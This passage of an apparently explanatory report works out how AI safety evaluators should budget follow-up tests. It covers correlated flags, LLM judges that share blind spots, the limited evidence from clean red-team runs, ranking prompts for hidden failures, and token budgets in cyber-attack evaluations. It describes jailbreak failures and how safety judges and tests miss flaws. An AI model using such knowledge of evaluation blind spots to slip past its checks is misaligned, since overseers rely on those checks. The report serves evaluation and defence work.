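With 20 first tests and eight follow-ups, the evaluator resolves an average of 2.00 flags at the lower rate, because eight follow-ups are nearly always enough. At the higher rate, the chances of at most zero, one, two and three flags add up to 0.0060, and the chances of at most four, five, six and seven are 0.0189, 0.0553, 0.1299 and 0.2520. The average number of unused follow-ups is the sum of all these chances, 0.46, so the evaluator resolves an average of 8 − 0.46 = 7.54 flags. Across both rates, the plan resolves an average of 0.8 × 2.00 + 0.2 × 7.54 = 3.11 flags.

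| First tests | Follow-ups affordable | Resolved if the rate is 10% | Resolved if the rate is 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.45 | 5.00 | 2.96 |
| 23 | 6 | 2.29 | 5.97 | 3.03 |
| 21 | 7 | 2.10 | 6.85 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 8 | 2.00 | 7.54 | 3.11 |
| 18 | 9 | 1.80 | 7.64 | 2.97 |

When results are correlated, the best reserve rises from 25 days to 40. Compared with the 25-day reserve, the larger one resolves 0.45 fewer flags in a normal round and 2.54 more when there is a shared flaw, which makes it the better choice at odds of four to one against a shared flaw. Even the best plan still resolves only 3.11 flags, compared with 3.81 when flags are independent.

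The variance of the flag rate is 0.2 × 0.28² + 0.8 × 0.07² = 0.0196. Dividing that by 0.17 × 0.83 gives a correlation of 0.14 between the flags of any two systems. This fairly small correlation doubles the standard deviation of the number of flags from 25 tests, from 1.9 to 3.9.

A stronger correlation does not always call for a larger reserve, though. Suppose the shared flaw has a 10% chance and raises the flag rate to 80%, while the normal rate stays at 10%. The mean is still 17%, and the correlation more than doubles, to 0.31. Yet the best plan is again 25 first tests and five follow-ups, which resolve 2.71 flags on average, against 2.60 for the 40-day reserve. The larger reserve does worse because a flaw this rare, though widespread when it occurs, makes the extra follow-ups useful in only one round in ten, while the evaluator gives up first tests for them in every round.

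### One follow-up for several systems

If flags share a cause, the evaluator may not need to follow them all up. Suppose one follow-up on any flagged system is enough to identify the shared flaw and settle every flag in that round. With 28 first tests and three follow-ups, the evaluator resolves an average of 2.27 flags in a normal round. In a round with a shared flaw it resolves all of them, an average of 12.6. The average over both cases is

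0.8 × 2.27 + 0.2 × 12.6 = 4.34,

which is more than any other split achieves. The best reserve falls from 40 days to 15, even lower than under independence, and it stays there if the evaluator needs two or three follow-ups to pin down the cause. If there is only an even chance that the flags can be settled together, the best reserve is 25 days. The two effects of a shared flaw then cancel out, at least with these numbers.

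So the evaluator needs some idea of when one system's test results can stand in for another's. The best evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), in which 150 small language models were given the same safety training and tested on the same set of over 3,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The paper compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. Two models built on the same base model had almost the same pattern of failures, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data differed too.

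An evaluator can therefore have some confidence in applying follow-up results from one system to another built on the same base model, but much less if the two systems share only their training data. Even with a shared base model, the most effective type of attack on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 67% of pairs. This fell to 27% when the second model's base came from a new training run. The main experiment used models with one billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models.

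Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a new purpose, so the new model starts from the old one's parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that a parent model's vulnerabilities pass to its descendants but not the other way round. When several descendants of a base model have flags, the most useful follow-up is therefore a test of the base model. An evaluator who can only examine a descendant may find a flaw that fine-tuning introduced, which would provide no evidence about the rest of the family.

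Evaluators cannot always tell which systems are related. On model-sharing platforms, developers report a model's parent voluntarily, and nobody verifies what they report. Comparing models' responses to the same prompts can provide a check. Chang and colleagues used responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts and, among 75 training runs, could match a model to another with the same base 98% of the time. An evaluator could compare flagged systems this way before deciding whether to give each its own follow-up.

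The shared cause may also lie in the test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that log analysis of agents on τ-bench uncovered a fault in an agent program from the benchmark's official repository, which included actual benchmark questions among its worked examples. The paper excludes that program's results from its analysis. One investigation was enough because the fault affected every model that ran inside the program. When many flags appear at once, checking the shared software is probably the cheapest follow-up.

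Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in pooled testing, where a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. Infections cluster in households and schools, so a positive pool often contains more than one case. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) considers tests that can miss diluted samples and proves that, under mild assumptions, this clustering increases the number of cases found per test. It also shows that the number of people screened per test can fall. An evaluator faces a similar choice between measuring problems found and measuring systems covered. A shared cause makes follow-ups more productive per flag, but it does not help to cover systems outside the group.

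### Follow-ups with the same blind spots

A follow-up that makes the same mistakes as the first test adds little information. Suppose each test misses 20% of flaws. If the misses are independent, both tests miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flaws. Now suppose that half of each test's misses come from a common blind spot, made up of the 10% of flaws that neither can detect. Each test also misses another 10% of flaws on its own, or one in nine of the remaining 90%. Together they miss

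0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%.

A second clean result is then much less reassuring than it looks, because almost three times as many flaws get past both tests.

Shared false alarms do similar damage. In the earlier illustration, a first flag meant a 47% chance of a flaw and a second, independent flag raised it to 88%. If half of each test's false alarms also have a common cause, the two tests both flag 71% of flawed systems and 5.3% of sound ones. With one system in ten flawed, two flags then mean a flaw with a probability of

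(0.10 × 0.711) / (0.10 × 0.711 + 0.90 × 0.053) ≈ 60%.

At the same costs as before (10 units for either mistake), the value of following up a flag falls from 3.24 units to 1.40.

This lets the evaluator work out how much a more independent follow-up is worth. In the 100-day example with independent flags, five-day follow-ups resolve 3.81 flags at best. If they share the first test's blind spots in this way, their total value is 3.81 × 1.40, or about 5.3 units. Independent follow-ups that took ten days each would resolve only 2.99 flags but be worth 9.7 units, and at 20 days each they would still be worth 6.4. With these numbers, an evaluator should prefer an independent follow-up to a repeat of the first test even if it takes four times as long. Shared blind spots can therefore raise the reserve indirectly, by favoring longer follow-ups that need a larger reserve.

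Many first tests use a language model to grade the tested model's answers, and the obvious way to vary a follow-up is to change this judge. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

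In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied nine judges and 39 graded models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Some of this could be because better models are more alike, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained after they controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. In a safety test, a judge could similarly overlook a harmful answer because it shares the tested model's misunderstanding.

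Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem. The information in a panel can be expressed as an effective number of independent judges,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

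Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and included a safety dataset, which makes their results especially relevant here:

| Panel | Error correlation, general dataset | Effective judges | Error correlation, safety dataset | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five open-weight models | 0.18 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 2.95 |
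| Three frontier models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.41 | 1.96 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 0.25 | 3.11 |

The ten judges in the top row are five open-weight models (models whose weights are public), each with two prompts. The three frontier models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, yet their errors were the most strongly correlated. On the safety dataset, they averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate. On the general dataset, the error correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was 0.07. Mixing the two groups therefore adds independent information, but the weaker models also make more errors. The frontier models' majority vote on the general dataset was still more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

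Other fields show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 was right. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Combining five of the programs by vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

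A second judge that expresses different opinions from the first does not necessarily make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. They measured how differently two models write by checking how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. A measure of shared failure beyond chance averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most similarly and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different.

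Most of these studies use questions with known answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often two safety tests miss the same flaw. They still give evaluators good reason not to count a second language model as an independent check just because another company made it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that models can agree simply because they saw the same benchmark questions in training. A follow-up should differ from the first test in its method, judge or team, and preferably in more than one. If a language model graded the first test, for example, human experts could read the transcripts, or a program could check whether the agent achieved the harmful outcome.

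### Repeated trials of the same task

Correlation also affects how much the evaluator learns from the first round itself. Suppose a test consists of 20 tasks with ten runs of each. That makes 200 trials, but the runs of a single task share its difficulty, wording and setting. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks and not within them. If m now stands for the number of trials per task, the effective sample size is

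total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 200 trials are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent trials. Running each task a thousand times would still give the equivalent of fewer than 40, because the ceiling is the number of tasks divided by ρ. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction for surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when tasks have different numbers of trials, their average is a reasonable substitute for m.

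The correction greatly weakens the evidence from a clean result. If an evaluator sees no failures in 200 independent trials, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. With 36 effective trials, the limit is about 8%. This figure is rough, since *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats substituting effective trials for actual ones as a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model for more exact work. It also shows that even weak correlation matters when groups are large: 25 prompts written from one template, with a correlation of only 0.1, carry about as much information as seven independent prompts. An evaluator who counts every trial as independent will therefore reserve too little capacity for deeper tests of clean results.

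Measured correlations for agents are often near 0.5 or above. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which requires agents to combine information from several documents. Ten runs of one GAIA task are therefore worth 2.7 independent trials at the lowest correlation and 1.3 at the highest, so repeats add less when an agent is more consistent.

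Asking the same judge to grade an answer repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt.

An evaluator estimating average performance should therefore run as many different tasks as possible, with few repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if variation between tasks is five times the variation within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. In the 20-task example, cutting the runs from ten per task to two leaves 40 trials with an effective size of 27. The evaluator keeps almost three quarters of the information with a fifth of the trials, and can use the other 160 on new tasks or hold them in reserve.

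Repeats are much more useful for studying a particular failure. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents 8,640 times on four scientific tasks, varying the instructions, time limit, model and other settings. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs with exactly the same set-up. A single run is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent will fail again under the same conditions, so a follow-up to a flag should include several runs.

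With few repeats, the first round can miss occasional failures. If an agent fails a task in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing the failure, but two runs have only a 19% chance. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury similarly note that spreading trials over many scenarios works well for estimating average performance, but finding consequential failures may require concentrating trials on fewer scenarios. In their data, 24 of 70 scenarios never produced a failure, so repeating those was wasted effort. An evaluator can run most tasks once or twice and reserve longer series for tasks where even an occasional failure would be serious.

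### Estimating correlation from past rounds

To find out whether flags arrive together, an evaluator needs a record of how many systems it tested in each past round and how many it flagged. If each round had n tests, the average flag rate was p, and the number of flags varied between rounds with variance V, a simple estimate of the correlation is

ρ ≈ (V / (n × p × (1 − p)) − 1) / (n − 1).

Suppose five rounds of 25 tests each produced 2, 3, 1, 12 and 3 flags. The average flag rate is 16.8%, and the variance of the flag counts is 19.7, compared with 3.5 if flags were independent. This gives an estimated correlation of 0.19. Without the round with 12 flags, the variance is lower than independence would predict, and the estimate drops to zero. If shared flaws occur in one round in five on average, there is a 33% chance that five rounds will contain none, so an evaluator with a short record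 can easily conclude wrongly that its flags are independent.

Estimating shared blind spots is harder because the evaluator has to know which systems had flaws. Hossain and colleagues record each judge's errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels and calculate how those errors correlate. An evaluator could do the same with two tests and a collection of systems with known flaws. Suppose each test misses 20% of flawed systems. Among ten flawed systems, the expected number that both tests miss is 0.4 if the tests are independent and 1.1 if half the misses are shared, a difference too small to detect. With 100 flawed systems, the expected numbers are 4 and 11, and the evaluator would probably notice the difference.

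The choice of comparison also affects the estimate. On two large leaderboards, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed, once they accounted for question difficulty. But the method could also hide real correlation. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, it attributed shared mistakes to difficult questions, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. An evaluator who compares two very similar tests could miss a real correlation in the same way.

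Two tests can miss the same flaw because they share a bias or because the flaw is hard to find. The risk is the same size in both cases, since the flaw gets through, but the remedy depends on the cause. A different judge may help if the tests share a bias, but if the flaw is hard to find, the evaluator probably needs a deeper test.

Correlation between repeated trials is the easiest to estimate, because every round with at least two runs per task provides data. The main danger is overestimating it. On GAIA's hardest questions, Mustahsan and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.43 for one agent from two runs per question, but 0.30 from 64 runs. With few runs, random variation within tasks inflates the variation between task averages. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the within-task variance, divided by the number of runs per task, from the variance of the task averages.

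A separate study to measure correlation is rarely a good use of a small budget. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems that write computer-aided design programs, found that even a small calibration study cost 28% to 77% as much as the evaluation it was meant to improve. When data are scarce, it is better to combine past rounds of similar tests and pull each test's estimate towards the group average, more strongly for tests with less data. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Hossain and colleagues apply a version of it to their judges.

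If the evaluator still can't tell how correlated its flags are, it can choose a plan that does reasonably well whether or not they are correlated. In the 100-day example, the best plan for independent flags is 25 first tests and five follow-ups, but it resolves 0.15 fewer flags than the best plan if there is a 20% chance of a shared flaw. The best plan for that correlated case is 20 first tests and eight follow-ups, which resolves 0.41 fewer flags than the best plan if flags are independent, so overestimating the correlation is the worse mistake here. A plan with 23 first tests and six follow-ups falls short of the best plan by only 0.03 flags in the independent case and 0.08 in the correlated one. An evaluator who considers the two cases equally likely should choose this plan and hold back 30 days for follow-ups.

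## Which first-round results should get the follow-up tests?

In the 100-day example, every flag was equally worth following up and no clean result was. An evaluator with time for only six follow-ups has a harder choice, because flags differ in severity and some clean results are wrong. The most alarming result is often a poor choice, because a follow-up is useful only if it could change what the developer does, and a very alarming result may already have settled that.

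### What a follow-up is worth

With the error rates used so far, a flagged system has a 47% chance of having a flaw, and a system with a clean result has a 2.4% chance. The earlier example set the cost of either mistake at 10 units. Suppose instead that withholding a sound system costs 20 units and releasing a flawed one costs 100.

Let p be the chance of a flaw, L the loss from releasing a flawed system and W the loss from withholding a sound one. As before, a developer with no further tests picks the option with the smaller expected loss, p × L for releasing the system or (1 − p) × W for withholding it. A follow-up that is always right would remove this loss, so it is worth

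min(p × L, (1 − p) × W).

The table gives the result for both outcomes of the first test, and repeats the calculation for a flaw that costs 500.

| First result | Cost of releasing a flawed system | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if withheld | Value of a perfect follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 100 | 47.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Clean | 100 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 2.4 |
| Flag | 500 | 235.3 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
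| Clean | 500 | 12.0 | 19.5 | 12.0 |

Following up the flagged result is worth more than four times as much as following up the clean one when a flaw causes 100 units of harm, but less when it causes 500. The value of following up the flag is the same in both cases because the developer would otherwise withhold the system, and releasing a sound one saves 20 units however harmful a flaw would be. Following up a clean result can stop the release of a flawed system, so its value rises with the harm.

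The two values are equal when the loss from releasing a flawed system is about 440, or 22 times the loss from withholding a sound one. When the loss from releasing a flawed system is above about 810, one clean result is not enough to justify releasing the system, and the value of following up that result levels off at 19.5.

Real follow-up tests make mistakes, which strengthens the case for using them on clean results. Suppose a flaw costs 500 units and the second test is independent of the first, with the same error rates. This test is worth nothing on a flagged system, because one that passes it still has a 16% chance of a flaw, and at these costs the developer should release only if the chance is below 20/520, or 3.8%. The follow-up would have to miss fewer than about 4.5% of flaws to clear a flagged system. On a system with a clean result, the same test is worth 7.7 units, because a flag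 would raise the chance of a flaw to 16% and the developer would stop the release. When harms are severe, the evaluator should therefore save its most accurate tests for flagged systems. A moderately good test can still be worthwhile on clean results if it doesn't share the first test's blind spots.

Some follow-up tests are worth far less than a perfect one. Srivastava gives the example of a trial run that records an AI system's errors but not its benefits. Such a run doesn't help a company estimate the benefits, though the company might still want it to learn about the risks.

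Someone also has to be able to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's deployment, argues that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it. Findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed its production system only three times in five months. More findings would probably have just waited to be addressed, although the same pattern would appear if the company bundled its changes into a few releases. An evaluator in this position should prefer follow-up tests that inform a decision the developer is about to make.

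### What a clean result proves

How much a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw depends on how often the flaw shows up. If a system fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes without a single failure, as shown in the table below. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

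| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A run of 520 prompts with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but a system that fails once in 10,000 trials would almost always pass the same test.

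Kaur also calculates the most that one result can change an evaluator's mind, which she calls the evidential ceiling. She compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. A clean result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

Suppose the evaluator initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely and then sees 520 clean trials. If the elevated rate is one in 100, the probability of the elevated-rate hypothesis drops from 50% to 7%. It drops only to 44% if the rate is one in 1,000, and to 49% if the rate is one in 10,000. Cutting the odds of that hypothesis to a tenth of their starting value takes 458 clean trials at one in 100, but 46,049 at one in 10,000. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. Even that many clean trials would not halve the odds if the elevated rate were below about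 1.4 in 100,000.

The required number of trials also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer needs 915 clean trials at a rate of one in 100 and 92,097 at one in 10,000.

One might expect a single failure to count for more than any number of clean trials, but this is true only of rare harms. With 520 trials and an elevated rate of one in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.54 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so the failure is the stronger evidence. The balance tips at a rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. At one in 100, the clean result is stronger, and a single failure even counts in the system's favour, because the elevated rate would have produced about five. (All this concerns how often a system fails. If the question is whether a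 model can produce something dangerous at all, one failure that the evaluator can reproduce nearly settles it, and a clean result says very little.)

In the running example, the first test catches 80% of flawed systems. If the flaw appears in only one trial in 1,000, a test with 200 independent trials catches 18%. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is then 9.2%, barely lower than the initial 10%. If a flaw causes a loss of 100 units, a perfect follow-up is now worth 9.2 units instead of 2.4. Clean results on rare failures are therefore among the more valuable ones to follow up, but running more of the same prompts is a very poor way to do it.

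A follow-up test is better if it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones more sharply. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as reassuring as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the experts instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns are less reassuring than one was at 10%. Evaluators who use this method have to count a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. They also need to try the method on a model that is known to have the problem. Kaur found that developers almost never report such a check.

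Evaluators can also get more information out of the prompts already in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fit a line to how those probabilities (suitably transformed) grow with the number of prompts, and extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases.

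Forecasting from probabilities avoids Kaur's limit because a probability carries more information than a pass or a fail. But the forecast assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Estimating each probability is also expensive if it means running the prompt hundreds of times. For an evaluator with access to the model's word probabilities, forecasting looks like a cheap way to decide which clean results need a follow-up test.

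### Choosing among thousands of clean prompts

Clean results usually far outnumber flags. The plan with 23 first tests and six follow-ups would produce about four flags and 19 clean results on average. A single test may also include thousands of prompts that the model handled without a failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita and Akin Broadwater tried to predict which such prompts would fail later.

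The experiment used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of risky requests based on regulations and company policies, and two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt five times in the first run and 150 times in a separate second run. A language model judged whether each answer was a failure. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if it produced no failures in the first run and at least one in the second.

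| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 trials per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 trials per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 trials | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 201 (25.4% of all) | 40 (18.7% of all) |

Five trials per prompt gave an almost perfect estimate of the overall failure rate, but missed about half the prompts that could make Qwen fail and nearly three quarters of those that could make Gemma fail. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would see no reason for follow-up tests.

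An earlier study supports this. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models which looked similar after three or fewer answers per prompt differed substantially after many. In a calibration run with 100 answers per prompt, the failure rate rose from 5.5% to 7.6% as Broadwater raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. A follow-up at a higher temperature may therefore reveal failures sooner.

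To rank the clean prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model made of many small decision trees on the results of the first five trials. Its inputs were a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 features of its wording, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a version of the model trained without any prompts that shared its intent, so the score couldn't rely on near-copies in the training data. They did not use the deep results in training.

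Following up the 10% of clean prompts that a trained model ranked highest found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice. Choosing the clean prompts most similar to the five closest prompts that had failed did nearly as well. It found 190 of Qwen's hidden failures, against 201 for the trained model, and 36 of Gemma's, against 40. Choosing the longest prompts worked fairly well for Gemma but was worse than chance for Qwen. An evaluator without time to train a model can therefore follow up the clean prompts most similar to known failures.

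For Qwen, the 10% budget covers 150 answers to each of 493 prompts, or about 74,000 answers, compared with about 28,000 in the whole first round. Random selection is also a weak baseline. The evaluator could instead spread those 74,000 answers evenly, giving every clean prompt 15 more trials. Suppose each hidden failure occurs in 2% of its prompt's trials. The even spread would then find about 27% as many failures as 150 trials on every prompt would, slightly more than the ranking found for Qwen. At a rate of 0.5%, it would find only about 14% as many, clearly fewer than the ranking. The paper doesn't include this comparison. Ranking prompts and then giving the best candidates fewer than 150 trials each might well find more failures than either method.

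Another weakness is the judge, which agreed with one of the paper's two authors on 80% of 200 answers. About a fifth of the answers it labelled as failures were acceptable to that author. One wrong verdict in 150 is enough to create a hidden failure that doesn't exist. The ranking may also have learned to predict the judge's mistakes, since the same judge labelled both rounds.

The evidence from a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, is thin. Without a safety prompt, the top tenth contained three of Qwen's 21 hidden failures, little better than chance. Even on AIRBench, three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth. A low rank is therefore a reason to test a prompt later, but it doesn't show that the prompt is safe.

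### Clean results from small token budgets

An agent that fails a long task may only have run out of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security company Irregular in which recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

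AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of larger token budgets by how long the tasks would take a person. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the most advanced models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

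By December 2026, even a limit of 50 million tokens was too low for the hardest tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That limit would have cut off at least half of those runs. A configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the planned version would probably have taken more tokens.

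Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits for six models on five benchmarks, with these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
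| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench partly reflects a small increase in the limit. To check whether a model has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare its score at the full limit with its score at half the limit:

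growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

Growth is measured as the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as a plateau. If a score rises from 40% to 42% over the last doubling, for example, it is growing at 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and the evaluator should expect more from a larger token budget. All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on a separate set of 71 short hacking tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual limit.

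Evaluators can choose which clean results to rerun by checking whether the agent's score was still rising as it neared the limit. This needs no extra runs because the runs at the full limit already contain the data. The check fails when the agent has had no success, since a score stuck at zero looks like a plateau. In The Last Ones, AISI avoids this problem by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the agent completed. An agent that gets further each time the budget doubles is a good candidate for a larger budget, even if it has never finished the attack.

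The kind of task also matters. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, as in hacking and programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they weren't. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a cyber test without this feedback may understate the risk.

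The evaluator also has to decide between one long run and several shorter ones. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems tested on four benchmarks all kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Beyond a certain length, though, a single session gained less from extra tokens than independent new attempts would have. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks set in a persistent environment, such as a computer system, so longer runs are probably the better follow-up for a simulated network attack.

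These reruns are fairly cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so five runs of each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. Successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. Follow-ups that take experts days or weeks cost far more.

Irregular suggests setting the new token limit using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is too low for many attempts to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and goes up again once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. The limit that minimizes it is sensible for measuring what an attack would typically cost. A well-funded attacker might pay more, so an evaluator worried about a catastrophic ability has reason to set a higher limit.

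### Four ways to rank candidates

The simplest rule is to follow up whatever is most likely to be flawed, as Broadwater and Broadwater do with prompts. A second rule multiplies that probability by the harm the flaw would cause. *From More to Better* (2026) similarly argues that whether a weakness should block a product launch depends on how often users meet it and how serious the consequences are. A third rule ranks results by the value of information, and a fourth divides that value by the cost of the follow-up.

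To compare them, take four systems. Withholding a sound system again costs 20, and follow-ups are always right.

| System | Chance of a flaw | Loss if released with a flaw | Days for follow-up | Chance × loss | Value of follow-up | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flaw almost certain | 95% | 100 | 5 | 95 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: flag, severe harm | 47% | 500 | 10 | 235 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| C: clean result, severe harm | 2.4% | 500 | 10 | 12 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
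| D: flag, moderate harm | 47% | 100 | 5 | 47 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Each rule puts a different system first: ranking by the probability of a flaw favours A, weighting by harm favours B, ranking by the value of information favours C, and ranking by value per day favours D. But the follow-up has little chance of clearing A, and the developer should withhold A unless it does. With 15 days, an evaluator who ranks by value per day would test D and C, for a total of 22.6 units. Either of the first two rules would produce 11.6 units.

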